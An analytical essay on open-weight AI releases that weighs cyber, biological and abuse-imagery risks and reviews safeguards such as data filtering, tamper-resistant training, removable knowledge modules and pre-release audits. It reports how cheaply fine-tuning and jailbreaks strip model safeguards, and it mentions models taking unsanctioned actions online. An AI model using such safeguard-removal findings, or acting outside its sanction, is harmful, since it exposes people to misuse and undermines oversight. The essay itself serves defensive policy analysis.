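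The cost of such work has fallen for everyone. Anthropic's testers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into an exploit. Kumari reported that this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. At that price, a software company can find out whether a flaw is serious enough to repair at once, and a criminal can build an exploit to attack people who haven't installed the repair.

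Attackers can let an agent act freely and ignore what it breaks. A defender's agent that wrongly blocks a payment system or restarts a hospital server causes damage itself, so organisations want proof that an action is safe before they automate it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, and expects that automated defence might struggle to keep up unless defenders change their approach. Defenders can use agents more freely to test software before it goes live, or to advise a person who makes the decision.

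This weakens the letter's claim about defence, at least for the autumn's attacks. The NCSC advised organisations to find out which of their systems are exposed to the internet, disconnect most of them from it, limit repeated requests and plant false passwords that reveal an intruder. These steps require staff, money and the authority to interrupt people's work, but not a powerful model. If an organisation had left a default password in place for years, the lack of a better open-weight model was not the reason.

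Powerful models help defenders more when attackers look for new routes into a network, and the best models for finding those routes are closed. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Defenders who can use the newest models therefore have a better tool for finding such routes than attackers who rely on open weights. The test ran without the models' cyber safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's warning that the test doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. The NCSC still urged organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days.

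Overall, the cyber evidence supports neither side's general claim. Attackers have gained more in the short run, because they can act at once and many of their targets had neglected basic precautions. Defenders may gain more over a few years, because each flaw they fix stays fixed and attackers have to find another. Those gains would mostly go to organisations able to install the fixes.

### Lambert's prediction

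Lambert went further than the letter when he claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open in April. He was answering specific forecasts. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic had warned that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought people who said such things had committed themselves to predicting that open models would soon do substantial and unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure, and that they were on course to be wrong.

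October then brought a run of critical flaws in widely used software and a suspected multibillion-dollar theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and some people called it Black October. On 30 October Lambert changed his wording more than his forecast. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He gave more credit to people who had calmly predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and thought the world was facing the first.

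By early December that reading was still defensible. The reported attacks had disrupted services and exposed a great deal of personal data, but they had not shut down a country's power or water. Reports that cybersecurity emergency responders were overstretched also fit Lambert's view, since he took them as a sign that the system was working. But his forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it allows for almost anything short of a collapse, including strained responders, a surge of hacks and an industry-wide overhaul.

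An acceleration of existing attacks is also more serious than it sounds when contrasted with a new kind of disaster. Cyberattacks already cost British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. If faster attacks of the familiar sort raised that by half, they would add nearly $10 billion a year in one country. Releasing Mythos openly could therefore have been a bad decision even if Lambert is right that it would not have been a catastrophe. The NCSC expects something close to this acceleration, with AI extending existing tactics more often than finding new flaws, but it also thinks Britain is likely to face AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028.

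### Biological weapons

Amodei's strongest reply to the letter is about biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years. A software company can copy one fix to every customer for almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, which he regards as close to the best case. The first of those vaccines won approval within a year of the virus's discovery, but producing and distributing enough for most of the world took much longer.

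Slow defence is the better supported half of the argument. The other half, fast attack, is a forecast about models that are "sufficiently capable", and it depends on how much practical help a model gives. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a workable plan, suitable materials and the skill to carry out the laboratory work. Let p, m and l be the chances of getting each of these right, given the ones before. The chance of success is then

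p × m × l.

The real percentages are unknown, but suppose, with invented ones, that a model raises a novice's chance of having a workable plan from 10% to 50%, and that the chance of managing everything else is 1%. Overall success goes from 0.1% to 0.5%. The difficulty of the laboratory work keeps the total low, but the model still makes success five times as likely. Help with planning alone could raise overall success at most tenfold here, because the chance of having a workable plan can't exceed 100%. A model that could also guide a novice through failed experiments would raise the 1% too, and the tenfold limit would no longer apply.

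That is why written tests are only partly informative. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for harm beat experts at long answers but not at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The two uplift studies from early 2024 used models that are now very old. Anthropic's cases from 2026 mainly involved trained scientists who already had laboratories and skills, so they provide little evidence about novices.

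Jailbreaks show even less about how much models help attackers in practice. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard took a week to remove the safeguards from Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced material on biological and chemical weapons. This is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't show whether a novice could have used the material.

No large AI-enabled terrorist attack had happened by October 2026, when *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examined how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first one. According to the paper, AI developers and government testers now consider a biological, chemical or cyber attack of this kind a credible concern.

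Public weights probably help defenders less in biology than in computer security. Hospitals and researchers benefit from models they can run privately, and some of that research will lead to medicines, but even with better models, medicines still need trials and factories. The people who would develop a vaccine in an emergency work for a fairly small number of institutions, which a closed developer can vet in advance. Millions of organisations have to defend their own networks, too many for any company to vet. For the most dangerous biological abilities, trusted access could therefore preserve most of D while withholding the model from novices.

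The mandatory tests that Amodei wants would work only if they included Chinese developers. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because these weapons threaten China too. The case for caution is stronger for biological weapons than for computer security, since a mistaken release could cause great harm long before a defence was ready.

### Sexual abuse imagery

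AI-generated sexual images of children are the clearest harm that open models have already caused. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, has observed that offenders still prefer open models for making it. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) relays two reasons: the models run offline on the offender's own device, and there are few if any opportunities to moderate the content or detect a crime. These reasons illustrate premises (1) and (2).

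This evidence is more direct than any for biology and easier to interpret than the cyber evidence. Offenders don't need expensive chips or years of training. Delay also helps little, because image models that are years old can already do the damage and will remain in circulation.

It is less clear how many of the images would exist without open models. Some offenders used photo-editing software before, and some would look for a closed service with weak filters. But researchers traced most of the generated images on the forums they studied in 2023 to open models. Casper, who researches AI safeguards at MIT, considers this one of the first areas where AI is doing widespread and devastating harm. A closed service with weak filters can do similar harm for a while, but its owner can repair the filters, keep records for the police and shut the service down.

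Defenders get very little in return. Researchers can use an open generator to produce lawful examples and study the traces it leaves, which may help build the tools that police and websites need to recognise abusive images. But a developer that kept its weights private could also help build them by cooperating. Defenders also can't respond quickly. Websites find known abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of digital fingerprints, and a newly generated image isn't in the database. After someone adds it, websites can block further uploads, but they can't remove copies on private computers.

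The letter's claim that open models broaden defence therefore fails for this harm, so a developer can't justify the risk by pointing to what defenders will do with the weights. Open image models also have many lawful uses that D leaves out, so some may still be acceptable.

### What outside scrutiny finds

The signatories' second argument was that openness makes models safer because more people can examine them. Openness does make examination easier. Anthropic could alter GLM-5.3's weights and test the result, which it could not have done with a competitor's closed model without that company's help. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research.

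However, a weakness also has to be fixed once it is found. After Amazon's researchers found one in Fable 5, Anthropic could repair it for every user. Mindgard told Moonshot about the Kimi jailbreak and had received no answer when CBS News reported on it. Developers can use scrutiny of a released open model to improve the next one, but that doesn't secure the copies people have already downloaded.

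In computer security the findings still help, because software companies can act on them without changing the model. Mozilla's repair protects Firefox users from every model that might have used the same flaw. Biology has no equally quick repair, so discovering a dangerous ability there after release mostly reveals a problem without providing a fix. Researchers have known for years how offenders misuse image generators, yet the old models are still available. Amodei's doubt is therefore justified for biology and image generators, while in computer security both he and the signatories have a point.

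### Single points of failure

Recent events best support the signatories' argument about concentration. In June, a US government order intended to protect national security forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. The National Security Agency lost access to Mythos along with everyone else, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*. By contrast, if one of the companies hosting Kimi K3 had shut down, its customers could have moved to another or run the model themselves.

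Closed developers can also be the source of an attack, as OpenAI was at Hugging Face. In August, after a series of incidents in which leading models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and said that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. If a handful of companies run the most capable systems, outsiders depend on those companies to notice a failure and admit it.

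But a developer that can cut off a criminal can also withdraw a model from the NSA. A society can limit how governments and companies use this power, but some risk of misuse comes with it. Open models have common weaknesses too. If thousands of firms build on the same weights, a hidden flaw affects all of them.

The strength of this argument depends on the harm. In computer security, it is a strong reason for defenders to keep a capable open model in reserve that will work during an attack or a government dispute. A model that is already public can often fill that role, so the argument is weaker support for a release that would also give attackers a new ability. In biology, a laboratory can usually wait a few days for a service to return, and a reserve model does not speed up a vaccine. For abuse imagery, having several image generators to choose from does not help victims.

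Concentration could also give a few companies, or the governments that control them, a great deal of economic and political power, because they would decide who may use the best models and on what terms. None of these cases measures that risk, and D leaves it out because it counts only attacks that defenders prevent. The letter's signatories would spread that power through competition. Amodei shares some of this worry, but he mainly fears an authoritarian government having the most powerful models, and he considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights. Someone who thinks concentrated power is the greater danger could reasonably accept some additional cyberattacks to reduce it, but accepting a substantial chance of a pandemic would be much harder to justify.

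## What developers can do before releasing weights

A developer that publishes weights can no longer filter or log the model's use, ban users or withdraw the model, but it still decides what the weights contain. The share of would-be attackers whom an open model's own safeguards stop (o in the inequality) is close to zero mainly because those safeguards are refusals, which anyone can remove cheaply. If a model had never learned how to make a virus more dangerous, an attacker would have to teach it, which is harder than removing its refusals.

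The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) compares techniques developers can use. The institute's researchers rated careful selection of training data and audits by testers with full access to the model among the most important. They called their ratings best guesses and didn't think any current technique could guarantee safety.

### Filtering the training data

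Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and researchers have found it very hard to remove afterwards, so it makes sense to filter out dangerous documents before training starts. Developers can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so they need a quick check for all of them and a more careful one for the few that look suspicious. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biology.

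1. They chose a target. WMDP-Bio is a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and 24,453 documents on the same subjects come with it. The material is fairly harmless in itself and stands in for knowledge that would be too dangerous to use in research.
2. They had a language model extract key terms from those documents, such as "pathogen".
3. They searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of them to need another look.
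4. They gave the rest to a classifier, a small AI model trained on 198,184 labelled examples. It estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and they discarded those that scored above a set threshold.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. This cut 8.42% of the pre-training documents, including a good deal of harmless text.

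The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to answer without seeing a list of options. They did somewhat better than chance on multiple-choice questions, but such questions can exaggerate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, while guessing at random among the four options would get about 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

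Next they tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP-Bio documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models still resisted, though this was more than ten times the fine-tuning that the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so a firm that adapts a filtered model to its own work shouldn't undo the protection by accident.

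This durability is less impressive given how little the attacks cost. Each took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or $68 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think the real obstacle will be getting good training material. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. A state with its own biologists could probably assemble it, but a novice could not. As with refusals, though, only one person has to do the work if that person then shares the retrained model.

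A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. They note that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may not add much. That is a fair point when the answer is a single fact, but it is weaker when a model can search for and combine hundreds of papers. Human experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with access to the internet.

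O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology, using documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This added little or no protection, and it often raised the model's scores on dangerous biology. They suspect that even wrong text made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

The study's main limits are its small models and narrow tests, which didn't cover planning an experiment or fixing one that had gone wrong. Filtering also has to be thorough, as OpenAI found when it halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect. Even so, the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes data filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

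### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering works for this kind of biology because the knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model trained without descriptions of a laboratory method is unlikely to infer it from novels and news reports. Filtering seems less reliable for general tendencies, such as rudeness. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing documents doesn't prevent a model from being rude or going along with a harmful request because neither requires special knowledge.

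Hacking depends partly on knowing facts, such as how a certain kind of attack works, but much of it is programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. Repairing the flaw takes the same skills. A developer could therefore remove every document about attacks from the training data and still end up with a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

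GLM-5.3 illustrates the difficulty, because its new hacking skill came from practice on software tasks, not from new pre-training documents. The same round of training raised the model's score on Z.ai's own programming test by 50%, according to TechNode (2026). Dropping the exercises that rewarded finding flaws might have slowed the growth of that skill. Z.ai would probably have had to give up much of the improvement in programming that customers wanted in order to prevent it altogether.

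Moonshot's results with Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this explanation, since removing cyber data and practice tasks from training reduced the model's hacking skill only modestly. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills that are closely intertwined with useful ones, as offensive security is with defensive security.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train the model on unfiltered data and then make its safeguards hard to undo. Some methods strengthen refusals, while others, known as unlearning, try to erase the dangerous knowledge itself. In both cases, the developer wants the model to stay harmless after an attacker's best attempt to change it and remain useful to everyone else.

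Let w be the published weights and t one way of altering them, so that t(w) is the altered model. Let A be the set of alterations the attacker can afford. K measures a model's harmful skill, U measures its useful skill, and λ is the importance the developer gives to usefulness. The developer then has to

choose w to minimise [the highest K(t(w)) for any t in A] − λ × U(w).

Making weights resist harmful modification is a two-level problem. The attacker, at the inner level, looks for the change that brings out the most harmful skill, while the developer, at the outer level, looks for weights from which even that change would bring out little, without making the model worse for other users. In practice, a developer can simulate an attack during training, measure how well it works, adjust the original weights so that it would have worked less well, and repeat.

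Before release, a developer can simulate only a few of the attacks a model may face. A real attacker can choose the training examples, the learning rate, the number of steps and the method, and can try again after a failure. Casper and colleagues observe that existing defenses train models against a narrow class of attacks, and a model that resists those may fail against an ordinary attack with different settings.

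Later tests have been much less favourable than the original claims. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best survive only several hundred steps. Part of that gap comes from the units, since a step can use many examples, and at 16 per step, 300 steps would use 4,800. But O'Brien and colleagues count in examples and still put the limit of the best methods at dozens or hundreds. The UK AI Security Institute likewise wrote that dozens of examples could undo current methods within minutes.

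Defences that last longer tend to damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left a well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to use. Other researchers had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

In tests, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, worked about as well as data filtering before any tampering. It also stopped a model from using a dangerous abstract supplied by the user, which filtering could not do. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly eroded this protection. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection against several attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the information that filtering had removed.

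*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forbidden subjects. The knowledge seemed to be gone at first, but fine-tuning on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, brought most of it back. That is roughly one six-hundredth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

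The likely reason, as with refusals, is that training a finished model leaves most of its knowledge in place. Researchers may find a method that removes more of it, but Casper and colleagues think there could be fundamental limits to what training after the fact can remove. For now, a developer shouldn't count tamper-resistant training as a reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without it.

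### Putting risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering keeps the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A company that wanted one model with advanced virology and another without it would have to train both, and training a leading model is extremely expensive. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get both from a single training run.

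GRAM adds extra groups of neurons, called modules, to each layer of the network, one for each risky subject. The main network learns from general text as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses the main network and the virology module together, but the learning goes mainly into the module. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four modules yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

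Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the main network is frozen while the module learns, but in the main test on real text, the main network also learned from about half of the batches of risky material. Raising that share makes the full model better at the risky subject but leaves more of that knowledge in place after the developer deletes the module. The researchers also switched on a random module during some of the general training so that the model would work well with or without it.

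For that test they trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised private code. Together these subjects made up about 1% of the text.

To measure what a model had learned, the researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything. They found the point in the ordinary model's training at which it predicted text on the subject equally well, and calculated

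compute ratio = training steps up to that point / all training steps.

A ratio of 1 means the model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary model does, and 0 means it has learned nothing useful about it. In an early experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic it was meant to keep and 0.61 on one it was meant to remove. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65. The scores on removed topics are well above 0 because a model trained on other stories can predict much of any new one. In later experiments, with models of up to 5 billion weights, the gap between kept and removed subjects grew with model size for both GRAM and filtering. This is encouraging for filtering too, since O'Brien and colleagues had tested it at only one model size.

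GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. In one experiment, the researchers labelled only half of the training text. Filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, while GRAM left 0.60. With filtering, the model still learned those subjects from the unlabelled half, which may help explain why halving some datasets did so little for gpt-oss. The researchers think that once a GRAM module has begun to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this advantage could matter more than the savings in computing.

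For an open release, the developer would delete the risky modules before publishing the weights and could offer the complete model to vetted customers as a service. This would extend trusted access to open models without distributing the riskiest weights. The company could still sell access to what it left out, which would remove one commercial objection to filtering. A developer that only wants to publish one harmless version has less need of GRAM, since it can train a single filtered model.

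Developers would need to protect the withheld module carefully. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had 49.2 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Switching a module back on completely restored the model's knowledge of the subject, so anyone who obtained a stolen module could add it to the public model with no further training. A leading model's modules would be much larger, but still far smaller than the full model.

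Developers are still a long way from being able to rely on this. The attack that GRAM resisted used only half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtered models. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, which is quite different from the practice that made GLM-5.3 good at building exploits. They also don't know how well the separation would hold up during later training, which is when GLM-5.3 gained its skill. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure that it ever will. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei was right to say only that there may be promising methods of this kind.

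### Testing the model an attacker could make

If these methods leave a dangerous skill in the model, the developer should find out before publishing the weights. Testers who can only send requests will learn how the model behaves with its safeguards on, while those with full access can also remove the refusals and fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute considers this worst-case test a crucial step before any open release.

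Few developers seem to test a model before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Casper and colleagues, whose survey covers mostly 2025, knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported doing this. They also found no standard procedure. Results can change with the training examples, the settings and the kind of alteration. Testers have mostly studied fine-tuning, but an attacker could also merge two models or cut parts out of one. Without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

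Even a good test gives only a lower limit on the danger, because someone else may find a better attack. GLM-5.2's score for building exploits more than doubled within two months of its release, after Z.ai trained it further. An auditor would therefore have to leave a margin for improvements a well-funded outsider could make, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

Outside tests often come after a model's weights are public. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and Fasano and colleagues date CAISI's assessment to 17 September. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows 442,064 downloads. Many may be repeats by the same users, but there are certainly too many copies to recall, whatever a later test finds. Earlier testing is possible, since the British and American institutes examined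 Kimi K3 before Moonshot published it.

Developers also need to be willing to change their release plans based on an audit. If testers find a seriously dangerous skill, the developer can remove that skill and test again, offer the model only as a service, or keep the model private. If the developer publishes on a fixed date regardless of the results, the audit can help it warn people about the danger but won't reduce that danger.

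### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Staged release gives a developer time to act on what it learns. The developer can start with selected testers, then offer access through a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. An intermediate stage could run some layers of the model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's. Casper and colleagues report that this slows the model down and that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encrypting the model so that it runs only with the developer's help currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

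Z.ai chose a simpler schedule for GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Axios reported that Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the core of Linux.

This was a change in practice. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't independent, but the claim is easy to check because it concerns a public announcement.

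The same article lists the protections that Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Anthropic's tests of the published model showed that people could easily get past it. The German website KIberblick judged in its article *GLM-5.3* that outsiders couldn't tell what the two weeks had achieved. They may have improved the model's refusals, but nobody outside Z.ai has compared the versions from before and after.

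The delay probably helped the partners more than it improved the safeguards. In the earlier browser example, users are safe three weeks after the model can find a flaw. If defenders get the model two weeks before attackers, users are exposed for one week instead of three. In the factory example, the same two weeks reduce the average exposure from nine months to eight and a half. Both figures assume that no other model could already find the flaws. But some defenders had had Mythos Preview since April, so for them Z.ai's delay added two weeks to a head start of more than four months. Partners without access to Mythos gained more from the delay.

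Two weeks can also be enough to find an obvious fault or prepare instructions for safe use, but it is very little time to rebuild a model that has learned something dangerous, because removing the skill at its source would mean repeating much of the training. As Z.ai acknowledged at the time, the delay doesn't restore any control after the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the models with the strongest hacking skills.

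Z.ai's licence does set one lasting condition. A company that sells access to the model and has revenue above $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. This applies to the giant cloud providers, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but not to small hosts, including the start-up that sells an altered GLM-5.3 without robust identity checks.

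### One careful developer among several

All of these measures apply only to the models of the developer that adopts them. An attacker looking for an unguarded model needs to find only one that is good enough. Suppose k companies can build a model with some dangerous skill, and each would publish it without effective protection with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

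1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each of five companies independently has a 20% chance of making a harmful release, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If one company becomes perfectly careful, the chance falls only to 59%. These numbers are invented, and real companies respond to one another, so one company's restraint might encourage others or might leave them a market to fill. Still, the benefit of one company's care shrinks as more companies reach the same level of capability.

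Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders only a few months before GLM-5.3 arrived. By the time Moonshot held back some of K3.1's hacking ability, attackers already had GLM-5.3, though Moonshot's restraint still kept a somewhat stronger tool out of circulation. A developer acting alone can achieve the most when it is well ahead of the others, because it then controls how soon the ability becomes public.

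A developer can also make it easier for its rivals to take precautions. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models, so another laboratory could start from a working filter. They did not publish the dangerous text they had removed. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists shared filters for weapons-related text as a research priority. People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed to it, which is some evidence that American and Chinese companies can agree on what to study.

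Developers may still be reluctant to use the results, because filtering takes effort, removes some harmless text and may lose them customers to a competitor that doesn't filter. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. Common rules could create those incentives, but they would have to cover every developer able to build such a model, which is why Amodei wants safety testing to include China.
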